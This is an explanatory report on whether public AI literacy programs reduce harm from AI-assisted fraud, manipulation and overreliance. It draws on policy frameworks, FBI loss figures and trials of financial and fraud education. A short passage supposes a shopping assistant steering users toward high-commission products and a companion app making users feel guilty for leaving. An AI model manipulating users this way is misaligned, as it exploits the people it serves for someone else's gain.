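# Can Public AI Literacy Programs Reduce Harm from Deceptive or Manipulative AI?

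## What are public AI literacy programs, and what harm are they meant to reduce?

A public AI literacy program teaches the general public, or a large part of it, how artificial intelligence (AI) works, how it misleads people and how to respond, through lessons or a campaign. It may be a school curriculum that runs for years, an hour-long library course or a fifteen-second video shown before an online clip. Police organisations, universities, charities, libraries and technology companies run these programs, and governments write frameworks for them.

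Sponsors usually justify these programs by saying that people who understand AI can get more out of it and should be harder to fool. The second claim, which is about harm, needs its own evidence, because someone can learn what a deepfake is (an AI-made or AI-altered image, video or recording that passes for a real person) and a month later still send money to a scammer who uses one.

### Definitions of AI literacy

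Many educators start from *What is AI Literacy?* (Long and Magerko, 2020), which defines AI literacy as the competencies that let a person evaluate AI critically, communicate and work with it effectively, and use it as a tool online, at home and at work. AI literacy in this sense does not require programming. Long and Magerko, researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology, reviewed 150 documents, including university syllabi, textbooks, papers on teaching AI and public opinion polls. They sorted the results under five questions: what AI is, what it can do, how it works, how people should use it and how people perceive it. The competencies include telling technology that uses AI from technology that does not, and knowing which problems AI handles well in order to decide when to use it and when to rely on human skill.

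Long and Magerko set out to learn what experts think non-technical people should know about AI, and what non-technical people get wrong about it. Those are sensible questions for a curriculum, but neither addresses which knowledge protects people from harm. The content also goes out of date. In 2020, Long and Magerko wrote that humans remained better at most tasks requiring creativity, emotion or social interaction, which few people would now say without qualification.

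The newest framework is for schools. The European Commission and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched the final version on 18 June 2026, after more than 2,000 people commented on a May 2025 draft. *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (Rowe, 2026) describes the framework's four domains as engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and shaping it. The framework is a common reference for educators, school leaders and policymakers, according to the European Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners*. It gives teachers a description of what pupils should be able to do at basic, intermediate and advanced levels, with sample activities, some of which need no computer.

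The framework gives protection a larger place than the 2020 list did. After the consultation, the drafters put more weight on self-regulation and healthy boundaries. Pupils should learn that AI systems are not human and that declining to use one can be a responsible choice. The framework also contributes to PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds. In *AI Literacy Framework published by OECD and the European Commission* (2026), KI-Campus expects PISA to cover "Media & AI Literacy" for the first time in 2029. The test will measure how well teenagers answer questions about AI, but not whether they come to less harm.

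### Legal duties and government efforts

The European Union's main law on AI, the AI Act, does mention harm in its definition of AI literacy. The current text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, defines it as the skills, knowledge and understanding that allow people to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, its risks and the "possible harm it can cause". The definition covers providers (who develop AI systems and put them on the market), deployers (who use them in a professional capacity) and "affected persons", a group that includes much of the public.

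Article 4 of the Act makes part of this a duty, which lawmakers softened in 2026. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure the AI literacy of their staff. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, they must only "take measures to support the development" of it, and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The law firm Lewis Silkin dates the change to 27 July 2026 in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Lawmakers explained in the preamble that a strict duty did not suit every kind of company and burdened smaller ones in particular. The Commission and the member states must now help companies comply, partly by publishing practical examples.

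For the general public the amendment changes little, because Article 4 never reached them. It concerns employees and others who operate AI on a company's behalf. A retired person who consults a chatbot at home is an affected person under the definition, but no company has a duty to teach her anything. (A separate provision, Article 50, does give her labels that identify an AI as an AI.)

Federal efforts in the United States are more scattered. The Department of Labor has an AI Literacy Framework, which Alliant's university teaching guide, *AI Literacy*, cites. In September 2025, the FBI and the American Bankers Association's foundation released an infographic on spotting deepfake scams. The US government has also made fighting scams, including through financial literacy, a priority of its 2026 G20 presidency, according to the OECD's *Protecting Consumers from Financial Scams and Frauds*.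 These efforts offer guidance and set priorities, but none is equivalent to Article 4.

### What current programs teach

INTERPOL (2026), the international police organisation, launched a campaign on 19 October centred on three short AI-generated videos about how criminals use deepfakes. Typical cases are a video call from a supposed colleague who wants a bank transfer, a call from a supposed relative in trouble, and an online romance with someone who does not exist. INTERPOL justifies the campaign by arguing that public understanding of these crimes remains low, while the tools can copy a face or a voice from only a small amount of online material.

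StaySafeOnline's *AI Fools* (2026), an American campaign that ran through April, covers some of the same ground with games, tip sheets and graphics that employers can pass on. Its most concrete advice is for families and teams to agree on a safe word in advance and require it from anyone who calls with an urgent request. This check works the same way however good the voice clone is. The campaign also warns people against pasting sensitive information into AI tools, which is a privacy problem more than a deception problem.

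The University of Canberra's one-hour course for Australians aged 55 and over is a media literacy course, though AI is one of the reasons for it. Participants learn to identify misinformation, check facts, find reliable sources and watch their own reactions online, according to the university's *60 minutes to media literacy*. The researchers chose examples from health, personal finance and renewable energy. *Fact from fiction*, a report by the news agency AAP, explains that older Australians look for health information online, scammers target their money, and climate change is politicised. A pilot ran in public libraries, and 97% of participating patrons said they would recommend it to a friend.

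Jeffrey Hancock's Social Media Lab at Stanford University is developing lessons on judging AI-generated information and avoiding AI-powered scams. Stanford Impact Labs' *Can Digital Literacy Interventions Build AI Know-how?* describes the work as early-stage. It follows a set of 15- and 45-second videos on general digital literacy, which taught habits such as lateral reading. This means opening new tabs to see what other sites say about a claim before reading further on the page that makes it. Hancock wants the AI lessons to teach similarly durable skills, because tips about visual flaws go out of date. He says of the old advice to count the fingers in a suspicious picture, "That might have been true in 2024, but not in 2026."

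### Who deceives whom

These programs aim at three harms that have less in common than the shared label suggests.

In AI-assisted fraud, one person uses AI to deceive another, who may never have used an AI system. People can protect themselves by checking the other party's identity through a second channel or refusing to pay in a hurry, but knowing how machine learning works helps little.

With manipulation by AI, the deception comes from the system the user is talking to, or the company behind it. An operator might instruct its shopping assistant to favour the products with the highest commission, or a companion app might make users feel guilty for logging off. The user has chosen the conversation and may well enjoy it. Advice that works against scam callers, such as calling back to check who they are, helps little here because nobody is being impersonated. Users would need to notice that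 someone else stands to gain from what the system tells them.

Overreliance means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong and one's own judgment or a check would have done better. It can happen without any intent to deceive, as when a chatbot gives a wrong drug interaction or invents a court case and the user acts on it. Long and Magerko's competency about AI's strengths and weaknesses is directly relevant here. Someone who distrusts a stranger demanding gift cards loses almost nothing, but a user who rejects everything an AI system produces also loses the correct answers, which make up much of its output.

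A lesson can reduce one harm but do nothing about another, or even make it worse. The INTERPOL campaign is about people who deceive others, mostly for money. The school framework focuses mostly on overreliance and children's relationships with chatbots. The Canberra course is a little harder to categorize, because much misinformation comes from people who want votes or attention rather than money.

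### What AI-related fraud costs

The most detailed official figures on losses from AI-related fraud come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). In 2025, the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where the public reports online crime, received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. That is about 2% of all complaints and 4% of the $20.9 billion in total losses. People aged 60 and over filed 3,143 of the AI-related complaints and lost $352 million.

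Investment scams, in which fake experts or cloned celebrities promote fake trading platforms, account for $632 million, or 71% of AI-related losses. They generated 4,356 complaints, with an average loss of about $145,000. Without them, the average AI-related complaint involves a loss of roughly $14,500, close to the average for non-investment complaints in general. Romance scams with a likely AI element cost victims $19 million. "Distress" scams, in which a scammer uses a cloned voice to pose as a relative in trouble, cost just over $5 million, well under 1% of the total. The family safe word is a sensible precaution against distress scams, but on these figures it addresses only a small share of the losses.

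These figures can err in both directions, because IC3 attaches the AI label to any complaint in which the information "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". The count leaves out victims who never realised that software wrote the messages, and it probably includes victims of a bogus "AI trading robot" even if a person ran the whole scheme without AI. The FBI points out that overall investment losses exceeded $8 billion, while those with a reported AI link were $632 million, and takes this gap to show that many victims do not realise AI was involved. That may well be true, but the gap would look the same if most investment fraud still did not use AI.

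The FBI's figures exclude fraud that is never reported to it, and AARP, the American organisation for older people, notes that fraud often goes unreported. The OECD cites a Global Anti-Scam Alliance estimate that consumers worldwide lost $442 billion to scams of every kind in 2025. That is about twenty times the IC3 total, though the two figures cover different places and use different methods. In an OECD survey, 69% of responding jurisdictions saw more reported scams and frauds in 2025 than in 2024. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) reported that 2025 was the first year in which the FBI reported AI-related losses separately, so it is unknown whether they grew at the same pace, and there is no earlier baseline for judging a campaign.

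A complaint that mentions AI also does not establish that AI caused the loss, since the same victim might have fallen for a human caller. A perfect lesson about AI might therefore prevent much less than $893 million in losses, or rather more if it made people warier of scams in general. The count also leaves out manipulation by AI and overreliance on it almost entirely. Someone whom a chatbot steers to a worse insurance policy is unlikely to notice, let alone report it to the FBI as a crime. The case for teaching people about those two harms has to rest on experiments.

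Education also competes with other remedies for the same losses, such as requiring banks and platforms to block fraud or repay victims. It therefore matters how much education helps, not only whether it does.

### Five rungs of evidence

One can judge a program on five rungs, each closer than the last to what the public cares about.

- **Reach:** how many people saw the video or attended the course.
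- **Knowledge:** what they can state afterwards, for instance what a voice clone is.
- **Performance in a test:** whether they can apply it when an examiner asks them to, such as by sorting advertisements from news.
- **Behaviour in daily life:** whether they do it unprompted, at home, when they are tired or frightened.
- **Losses:** whether they lose less money, or suffer less of whatever harm the program addresses.

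Success on one measure does not guarantee success on the next. People who can spot fakes in a test may still miss a real scam, because the test tells them that some items are fake and a scam comes with no such warning. Even if a program changes people's behaviour, it may not save any money, because the people who change might not have paid anyway, or the fraudster might switch to a story the course did not cover.

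The current programs stand on very different rungs:

| Program | Main target | Highest rung with a result | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTERPOL deepfake campaign | AI-assisted fraud | None at launch | – |
| StaySafeOnline, *AI Fools* | AI-assisted fraud, oversharing | None given | Survey figures on need only |
| Commission and OECD school framework | Overreliance, boundaries with AI | None yet | PISA will test pupils in 2029 |
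| University of Canberra course | Misinformation, scam content | Performance in a test | Scores up 23% at once, 11% after three months |
| Stanford Impact Labs, earlier videos | Misinformation | Behaviour in daily life | Better browsing among some older adults |
| Stanford Impact Labs, AI literacy project | AI-assisted fraud, overreliance | None yet | Early stage |

In the *AI Fools* organisers' 2025 survey, 58% of users reported no training on the security or privacy risks of AI tools, and 43% had shared sensitive work information with AI without their employer's knowledge. These figures don't show whether training would help, though campaign sponsors often treat such figures as evidence that it would.

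Stanford's earlier videos have the strongest record of the group. They reached more than 10 million viewers as YouTube advertisements, and Stanford Impact Labs estimates that improving digital literacy this way cost $0.22 per person. In small experimental groups, about a quarter of adults aged 55 and over frequently used the techniques in their own browsing, and browsing data showed them visiting better sources. Such evidence of behaviour is rare and valuable, but it concerns misinformation rather than AI, and people who choose better news sites won't necessarily refuse a fraudulent request for a bank transfer.

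The Canberra results come from 79 people. Immediately after the one-hour session, their media literacy scores were on average 23% higher, they were 27% better at telling reliable from untrustworthy content, and they were 32% more confident in their ability to verify information. Three months later, the average score was 11% above the starting point, so about half of the gain had been lost. This shrinking of an effect over time, called decay, is a serious problem for any program meant to protect people from a scam that may arrive years later. The University of Canberra researchers want the course to become part of a national initiative in which people regularly refresh their skills.

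### How a trial measures an effect

The Canberra researchers compared participants' scores with their own earlier scores, but scores can rise for reasons other than the teaching, such as familiarity with the test. The participants had also responded to news coverage, social media advertisements and library posters, so they had some interest in the subject. The same hour of teaching might do less for people with less interest.

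A randomized trial deals with the first problem. Researchers randomly assign people to a group that gets the program or a control group that does not. With enough people, the two groups start out alike on average in age, wealth and caution, so a later difference beyond what chance would produce is due to the program.

Suppose a city randomly selects 1,000 of 2,000 residents and invites them to a course on AI scams. Only 400 attend. A year later, 70 of the 1,000 uninvited residents (7%) have lost money to a scam, compared with 62 of the 1,000 invited residents (6.2%). Those 62 consist of 16 of the 400 who attended and 46 of the 600 who didn't.

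People who sign up for a course on scams are probably careful already, so the gap of 3.7 percentage points between those who came (4%) and those who did not (7.7%) may not be due to the course alone. One of Stanford's findings may have a similar problem. Participants reached through trusted community groups improved more than those from an online survey panel, and the team credited trust in the messenger. But people who choose to attend a free workshop may also be keener to learn.

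The safer comparison keeps everyone in the group they were assigned to by lot, whether or not they attended. The difference between the groups is the intention-to-treat effect, here 7% minus 6.2%, or 0.8 percentage points. If the invitation alone had no effect on people who stayed at home, the whole difference comes from the 40% who attended, and the effect on them is 0.8 divided by 0.4, or 2 percentage points. A teacher may care most about the effect on people who attend, but a government deciding whether to pay for the program should care about the 0.8 points, because some people invited to a real program won't attend either.

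Researchers often report effects on test scores in standard deviations (SD), which measure how much scores typically vary between people. This gives them a common unit for different tests, since a gain of "23%" can mean different things on each. Suppose the same residents also take a quiz on scams. The uninvited residents average 60 points with an SD of 15, and the invited residents average 63. The effect is 3 divided by 15, or 0.2 SD, which puts the average invited resident ahead of about 58% of the uninvited.

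With 2,000 people, that quiz result would be very unlikely to arise by chance. But chance alone would produce a difference in losses at least as large as the one here, 62 victims against 70, nearly half the time. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true effect of 0.8 percentage points, the city would need about 15,000 people in each group and a year of follow-up. A quiz needs a few hundred people and an afternoon, which is one reason so many evaluations measure only quiz results.

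## What does financial education show about the size and duration of effects?

Financial education has been tested in the kind of large, long trials that AI literacy programs still lack. The reasoning behind both is similar. People face increasingly complicated products, some sellers profit from their mistakes, and governments respond by teaching. Researchers have run dozens of randomized trials of financial education, on groups from Peruvian schoolchildren to domestic workers in Singapore, a few of which followed participants for years. Researchers still disagree about how much good it does, though less than the two best-known summaries suggest.

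### Two meta-analyses

*Financial Literacy, Financial Education and Downstream Financial Behaviors* (Fernandes, Lynch and Netemeyer, 2013) was the first meta-analysis of financial education, meaning that it combined the results of many studies into an average. It covered 201 studies from 168 papers. In 90 of the studies, people received some teaching. In the other 111, researchers only tested what people knew and related it to how they handled money.

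Financial education explained about 0.1% of the variance in how people saved, borrowed and planned, and 0.06% in low-income samples. The effects also faded, and even those of a long course were negligible after 20 months or more. These results seemed to support the legal scholar Lauren Willis, who had argued in 2009 that nobody could properly claim financial education was at all effective.

In *Financial Education Affects Financial Knowledge and Downstream Behaviors*, Kaiser, Lusardi and colleagues (2020) pooled 76 randomized trials with over 160,000 participants. They found average effects of 0.20 SD on knowledge and 0.10 SD on behaviour, which they described as at least three times as large as the earlier average.

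The two results look further apart than they are because they use different units. Fernandes and colleagues worked with the correlation, r, between receiving the teaching and behaving as the course recommends. The share of variance explained is r², so 0.1% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.03 (0.032 before rounding). For two groups of equal size, a correlation converts into a standardized difference, d, as follows:

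d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

A correlation of 0.032 is equivalent to an effect of 0.064 SD. Kaiser's estimate of 0.10 SD is about one and a half times as large. The "three times" figure comes from a narrower comparison that uses only the 15 results Fernandes and colleagues took from randomized experiments. Those results had an average correlation of 0.009, or 0.018 SD, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

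| Average effect on behaviour | Results or trials | SD | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fernandes and colleagues, all interventions | 90 | 0.064 | 0.1% |
| Fernandes and colleagues, randomized only | 15 | 0.018 | 0.01% |
| Kaiser and colleagues, similar weighting to Fernandes | 64 | 0.065 | 0.1% |
| Kaiser and colleagues, preferred weighting | 64 | 0.100 | 0.25% |
| Kaiser and colleagues, corrected for publication bias | 64 | 0.043 | 0.05% |

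With similar weighting, the newer trials explain about 0.1% of the variance, the same figure that had made financial education look useless. The abstract of the published version, Kaiser, Lusardi and colleagues (2022), no longer includes the "three times" comparison.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether explaining 0.1% of the variance is a small effect. Kaiser and colleagues argue that this measure makes useful effects look minuscule. Their example is structured teaching programs in developing countries, which typically raise test scores by 0.13 SD. That is only 0.4% of the variance, but other researchers equate it with more than half a year of ordinary schooling.

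An effect that explains little of the variance can also matter in fraud prevention. Suppose a course cuts the share of people who lose money to a scam each year from 7% to 5.4%. That is nearly a quarter fewer victims, which most governments would welcome, but the course explains only about 0.1% of the variance in who becomes a victim. An average effect on saving and borrowing doesn't show that a fraud course would achieve this, but the 0.1% figure alone is not a good reason to dismiss a program.

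### Why the estimates differ

Most of the change in the randomized results comes from new trials. Fernandes and colleagues had only 13 papers with randomized experiments. Their other 75 intervention studies found larger effects, but these compared people before and after a course or used a control group that was not randomly assigned. As more randomized trials were published, their average effect rose to roughly the size the weaker studies had found, although in 2013 it was reasonable to infer that the effect shrinks towards zero as the research gets better.

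Some of the early numbers were also wrong. Kaiser and colleagues could not reproduce the average that Fernandes and colleagues had reported for randomized experiments, and they found four coding errors. Fernandes and colleagues had recorded an Indian experiment on rainfall insurance as having a negative effect on saving, when it had a positive effect on buying insurance, and had classified three randomized experiments as non-randomized. Their average was based on so few results that a few coding decisions could change it.

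The estimate rises from 0.065 to 0.10 SD because of how the studies are weighted. Fernandes and colleagues assumed that every program had the same true effect and that results differed only by chance, so the largest and most precise studies dominate the average. Kaiser and colleagues prefer to assume that true effects vary, which gives small trials more weight. Their assumption is more realistic, since the programs ranged from about half a minute of instruction to 108 hours. By their estimate, at least 86% of the variation between trials reflects real differences rather than chance.

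However, giving small trials more weight may exaggerate the average effect, because small trials report larger effects. One likely reason is publication bias. Researchers and journals may leave disappointing results unpublished, and a small trial needs a large effect to look convincing. The median trial could reliably detect only effects of 0.2 SD or more, twice the average effect on behaviour. Kaiser and colleagues corrected for publication bias in several ways. A regression that estimates what a perfectly precise trial would find gives 0.043 SD. Keeping only the 31 trials that could detect an effect of 0.2 SD gives 0.047 or 0.068 SD, depending on the weighting. The seven trials that could detect an effect of 0.1 SD average 0.04 SD.

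Kaiser and colleagues conclude that the positive effect is robust, and the evidence does support an effect above zero. Its size is less robust, since the corrections reduce the headline figure by between a third and more than half. For a government planning a national program, I am inclined to trust the larger trials, so roughly 0.04 to 0.07 SD is a better guide than 0.10.

Newer trials give little support to the claim that poorer people benefit less from financial education. Fernandes and colleagues found a small but statistically significant difference, but in the newer trials the average effect on behaviour is 0.099 SD for low-income participants and 0.104 SD for others.

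### The gap between knowledge and behaviour

Kaiser's averages put the effect on knowledge at twice the effect on behaviour. An SD on a quiz and an SD of savings measure different things, so this ratio is not the share of learners who act on what they learned. But within the data, the groups that learned more did not change their behaviour much more. Courses in rich countries taught people more than courses in developing countries (0.26 against 0.14 SD) and changed their behaviour by about the same amount (0.11 against 0.09 SD). Children under 14 had the largest average gain in knowledge, 0.28 SD, and the smallest change in behaviour, 0.06 SD. The knowledge figure for children comes from only seven trials and is very uncertain, and children have little money to manage. Still, these results are a reason not to judge a school AI curriculum by its test scores.

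Effects also varied by type of behaviour. They averaged 0.15 SD on budgeting and 0.10 SD on saving, but only 0.04 SD on credit, a category that includes defaults and late payments. The credit estimate is not quite distinguishable from zero, and it turns slightly negative after correction for publication bias. The evidence that courses encourage sensible habits is therefore stronger than the evidence that they prevent costly mistakes, which is mostly what programs against deceptive AI aim to do.

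Surveys can hide this gap. In the 111 studies that only measured knowledge, Fernandes and colleagues found that knowledge explained 1.8% of the variance in behaviour, about 16 times as much as teaching did. People who know more about money tend to manage it better, but the knowledge may not be the reason. In a survey of 543 American adults, Fernandes and colleagues also measured traits such as long-term planning and confidence in searching for financial information. Once they allowed for these traits, knowledge no longer had a detectable link with four of the five behaviours they examined. Similarly, a survey showing that people who understand AI fall for fewer fakes would not establish that their understanding was the reason.

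In a trial in Uganda, however, the change in behaviour outlasted the gain in knowledge. Horn, Jamison and colleagues (2022), in *Five-year impacts of group-based financial education and savings promotion for Ugandan youth*, randomly assigned 240 church youth clubs to a 15-hour course, a group savings account, both or neither. After a year, members of clubs that took the course knew more about finance and trusted banks more. After five years, the knowledge gain had essentially disappeared, but savings and income were still higher than in the control group. Savings and income also rose in clubs that received only the account, even though their members had shown no measurable gain in financial knowledge.

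Horn and colleagues take this as a sign that people may not need to gain or keep textbook knowledge to change their behavior. The estimates are imprecise, and the researchers reached only 70% of the original participants after five years. But anyone judging the course by a quiz at that point would have concluded that it failed, when it may well have worked. An account also did about as well as the lessons and cost less than half as much per person ($29 against $63).

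### How long effects last

Fernandes and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how each study's effect depended on the hours of teaching and the months since it ended. In this model, an hour of teaching immediately before a decision has as much effect as 12 hours ten months earlier. After 18.5 months, even 24 hours of teaching has no detectable effect. They therefore proposed a narrower role for "just in time" education, which people receive shortly before the decision it concerns.

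That is a lot to conclude from the data they had. Only 29 papers reported the delay at all, and the model used them to fit several curves at once. Kaiser and colleagues reran a similar model on 52 studies and found no statistically significant relationship between delay and effect. They also averaged the trials by how long after the teaching researchers measured the outcome:

| Time since teaching | Effect on behaviour (SD) | Trials | Effect on knowledge (SD) | Trials |
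|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 6 months | 0.10 | 34 | 0.23 | 36 |
| 6 months or more | 0.07 | 28 | 0.14 | 15 |
| 12 months or more | 0.09 | 18 | 0.14 | 5 |
| 18 months or more | 0.07 | 10 | – | 0 |
| 24 months or more | 0.06 | 7 | – | 0 |

The effect on behaviour seems to shrink a little after six months and then stay roughly level. But each row of the table covers different programs, so the table does not track the same people over time. Only seven trials measured effects at two years or more, so the true average at that point could be anywhere from almost zero to 0.11 SD. Kaiser and colleagues therefore say that the evidence neither supports nor refutes decay beyond six months. I think they are right, so a government cannot use either meta-analysis to decide how often to repeat a course.

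Individual trials with long follow-ups are more informative. The largest began in Brazil in 2010, with 892 public high schools and about 25,000 students. Half the schools, chosen at random, received textbooks and teacher training and taught financial topics in mathematics, science, history and Portuguese lessons over 17 months. By the end, their students scored a quarter of an SD higher on a test of financial proficiency. They were also more likely to save and to keep a budget, but they used credit cards and other expensive products more and were more likely to be behind on repayments.

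Bruhn, Garber and colleagues (2024), in *The Long-Term Impact of High School Financial Education*, then traced nearly 16,000 of the students through central bank records, up to nine years after they left school. The bad results had reversed, and the share of students with credit card debt was 1.4 percentage points lower among those who had taken the course than in the control group, where it was 23%. The shares using overdrafts and making late repayments were each 0.9 points lower, compared with control group rates of 11% and 15%. The effects on card debt and overdrafts were as strong after eight or nine years as after five to seven.

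These changes are small, at roughly 0.03 SD each. That is an eighth of the original gain in test scores and about the same size as the 0.8-point fall in scam victims in the imaginary city above. The results are unusually credible because lenders, rather than students, reported the data. Their main weakness is that the researchers could match only 45% of the original students to a taxpayer number, though the treated and control students they matched had similar characteristics at the start.

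The other long follow-up is from Peru, where a trial in 300 public high schools raised students' financial knowledge by 0.14 SD (Frisancho, *The Impact of School-Based Financial Education on High School Students*). The program cost $4.80 per pupil (Kaiser and colleagues). *Is School-Based Financial Education Effective?* (Frisancho, 2020) found that three years later, treated students were less likely to have a negative credit record over unpaid bills. *Lasting Lessons* (Frisancho, García and colleagues, 2025) examined outcomes after seven years, using data on nearly 60,000 people. Treated students had 7.2% more total debt than the control group, and their loans were 7.8% larger on average. They had moved away from revolving credit, such as card balances that roll over from month to month, and their borrowing terms were slightly better. Their repayment record was no different from the control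 group's.

School lessons can therefore affect what people do with money many years later, beyond the 20-month limit in the 2013 model. Both programs were part of ordinary schooling, though, and Brazil's ran for 17 months. An hour in a library or a short video provides much less teaching. Kaiser and colleagues describe a similar contrast in the United States, where recent state requirements for personal finance teaching in high school have improved credit scores and reduced defaults. A study of requirements from 1957 to 1982, which often amounted to a single lecture by a visiting bank representative, found no effect on investment or credit management.

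### Are the lasting changes benefits?

The students in Brazil borrowed less and the students in Peru borrowed more, and one could present either result as a success. Meta-analyses do not show which is better. Kaiser and colleagues counted an increase in borrowing as good or bad depending on the program's goal. An average effect of 0.10 SD therefore means that people moved toward that goal, which may not have made them better off.

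The case for a benefit is stronger in Brazil. Credit cards and overdrafts there charged up to 328% interest a year, and probably few students were better off for paying that. But the course also did some early harm. Students who had taken it were more likely to have a loan from around the time of the program that fell more than a year behind and was written off by the lender. The records contain no account balances, so nobody knows whether the students became wealthier. Eight to nine years after school, they were 0.7 percentage points more likely to own a registered microenterprise and 1.2 points less likely to have a formal job. Bruhn and colleagues cite national earnings data suggesting that this switch need not lower income, but some people would prefer a formal job.

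In Peru, students had larger debts but their repayment did not change, which suggests that they did not borrow more than they could handle. They may have used the loans for something worthwhile, or they may only be paying more interest. Formal employment and business formation did not change, so there is no sign that the extra borrowing led to either. Access to credit also increased more for students with better school results. I think that the program made people more capable borrowers, but that its effect on their welfare is unknown.

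Fraud is easier to assess, because money that goes to a scammer is a loss by anyone's standard. With overreliance on AI, a course might lead people to use chatbots more or to trust them less, but whether that is an improvement depends on how often the chatbot was right.

### How far the comparison with AI carries

A student who learned in 2011 that card debt is expensive could still use that knowledge in 2020. Lenders do redesign their products, and some profit from customers' confusion, but they do not usually make changes to defeat a lesson. A lesson on the visual flaws of AI-generated pictures, however, can be out of date within two years, and a fraudster who notices that a story has stopped working will try another. The Brazilian results are therefore probably too optimistic a guide for teaching about how fakes look or sound, because even people who remember the lesson may be relying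 on something that is no longer true.

Borrowers also get feedback. A card bill arrives every month, so a teenager who overspends finds out fairly soon and loses fairly little money. Bruhn and colleagues suspect that the early harm turned into a later benefit because students experimented with credit, noticed that it was a bad deal and stopped. Scams don't give people this chance to learn, because years may pass between attempts and the first mistake can cost someone their savings. Users may never find out that they accepted a wrong answer from a chatbot or that it steered them towards a worse product.

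In other ways, protection against fraud may be easier to teach than saving. Saving requires money and repeated self-denial, and Kaiser and colleagues note that some people cannot apply what a course teaches because they lack the resources. A rule such as "hang up and call back on a number you already have" takes a few minutes to follow and, like the family safe word, works however good the voice clone is.

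The Brazilian trial offers some support for simple rules. Its textbooks contained clear instructions to save and budget, and students did both. The textbooks also covered the advantages and disadvantages of expensive credit without discouraging its use, and students at first borrowed more. Bruhn and colleagues suggest that the difference in clarity explains the difference in behaviour, but they did not test this by giving some schools clearer instructions on credit, so it remains a plausible reading of one trial.

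Even a good rule only helps people who think of it during the call, and scammers design their calls to prevent that. People practise budgeting every month, but someone might hear the call-back rule once and first need it six years later. The rule also works against a caller who impersonates a bank or a grandson, but it does little against fake investment platforms, which account for most of the AI-related losses reported to the FBI, because a victim who calls the platform back reaches the fraudster. Those victims need a different rule, such as checking with the financial regulator before sending any money.

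There may be no simple rule for avoiding overreliance on AI. People who followed the rule "never trust a chatbot" would reject many correct answers, just as people who followed "never borrow" would miss out on sensible mortgages. A course has to explain AI's strengths and weaknesses and leave the judgment to the user, as the Brazilian course did with credit. Such a course could plausibly lead people to use AI more before they learn to use it well, and an evaluation that stopped after a few months would detect only the increase in use.

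## Does teaching people about fraud reduce what they lose?

In most trials of fraud education, researchers give people a short lesson, then ask how they would respond to invented offers or messages. This does not test whether people apply the lesson during a real call. In one large trial in Uganda, researchers also asked people months later whether they had lost money to fraud, and fewer people in the trained group said they had.

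### Lessons on fraudulent investments

*Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?* (Burke, Kieffer and colleagues, 2021) reports an American trial of lessons about investment fraud, the costliest kind of AI-related fraud in the FBI's figures. In May 2019, the researchers randomly assigned 1,976 adults from a nationally representative panel to watch a three-minute video, read a text with the same content or get no lesson. The lesson covered five sales techniques that fraudsters use: promising huge returns, posing as experts, claiming that many similar people have already invested, creating false urgency and giving small gifts so that the target feels obliged.

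Everyone then rated, from 1 to 10, how likely they would be to invest in each of three pitches if they had the money. Two pitches were adaptations of real frauds, and the third came from a large brokerage firm. Three months later, the researchers offered half of the people who had received a lesson the other version as a reminder, so people who had seen the video were offered the text. After six months, the researchers surveyed 1,780 of the participants again and included some new pitches.

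| Average willingness to invest (1–10) | No lesson | Text only | Video only | Lesson and reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds, straight after the lesson | 5.4 | 3.0 | 3.2 | – |
| Honest offer, straight after the lesson | 5.1 | 4.5 | 4.8 | – |
| Frauds, after six months | 5.8 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

The lesson immediately reduced willingness to invest in the frauds by about 40%. Willingness to make the honest investment fell much less, so the lesson did more than make people wary of investing in general. Without a lesson, participants put the chance of losing money in the frauds at 29%, slightly lower than for the honest offer. The lesson raised their estimate for the frauds to about 55%.

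After six months, a single lesson had no detectable effect. People assigned to a reminder rated the frauds 0.55 points lower than the control group did, about a quarter of the original effect, and were no less interested in the honest offers. This intention-to-treat estimate includes everyone assigned to a reminder, 92% of whom received it.

Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2022) conclude in the abstract of the published version of *Can educational interventions reduce susceptibility to financial fraud?* that effects last for at least three months "if, and only if" people get a reminder. The study's design does not support the "only if". By the final survey, people who got a reminder had last seen the material three months earlier, while the others had last seen it six months earlier. The researchers did not test anyone three months after a single lesson, so they cannot tell how much of the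 difference comes from repetition and how much from recency. Either way, a campaign would need to repeat its lessons.

The reminder had almost no effect on the third of participants with the lowest scores on cognitive tests, who probably needed it most. Those in this group who had read the text once and got no reminder were less pessimistic about the frauds after six months than similar people who had received no lesson. Results by financial literacy were similar but less certain. Burke and colleagues point out that more financially sophisticated people are more likely to invest, and that fraudsters may target them more, so a lesson that helps only them could still prevent substantial losses.

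Even after a lesson and a reminder, participants were more willing to invest in the frauds than in the honest offers, which they rated 4.6 on average. Fraudsters still had an advantage over honest firms because they could promise any return. Participants were also answering questions about imaginary money, so the trial cannot show how much anyone would have lost.

### Lessons on fake messages

Teaching people the warning signs of fraud does not always make them better at spotting it in tests. *Navigating the Rise in Non-Institutional Digital Fraud* (Byrne, Putman and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 780 people, most of them small business owners, at a university laboratory in northern Nigeria in July and August 2022. One group got no warning, and another read a general warning about fraud. The third group got the general warning and a list of seven signs of fraud, which they had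 to write down from memory and then correct. The fourth got the list with worked examples, in a lesson of up to 25 minutes. Everyone then judged 20 fictional messages, half of which represented genuine ones.

None of the lessons improved overall accuracy. People who took the longest lesson correctly identified 3 percentage points more of the frauds, which could easily be due to chance, and about 5 points fewer of the genuine messages, which is borderline significant. These results are disappointing, especially since the test came straight after the teaching. But the experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and even the control group knew to look for fraud because that was the task.

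Four weeks later, people who had taken a lesson still knew more about the signs of fraud. They had also left the laboratory more confident in their judgments and more trusting of digital financial services, although their judgments were no more accurate. More trust is welcome if people can tell who deserves it, but Byrne and colleagues warn that such lessons could make people complacent. They also cite an online experiment in Kenya in which scam tips did not make people better at telling scams from genuine messages.

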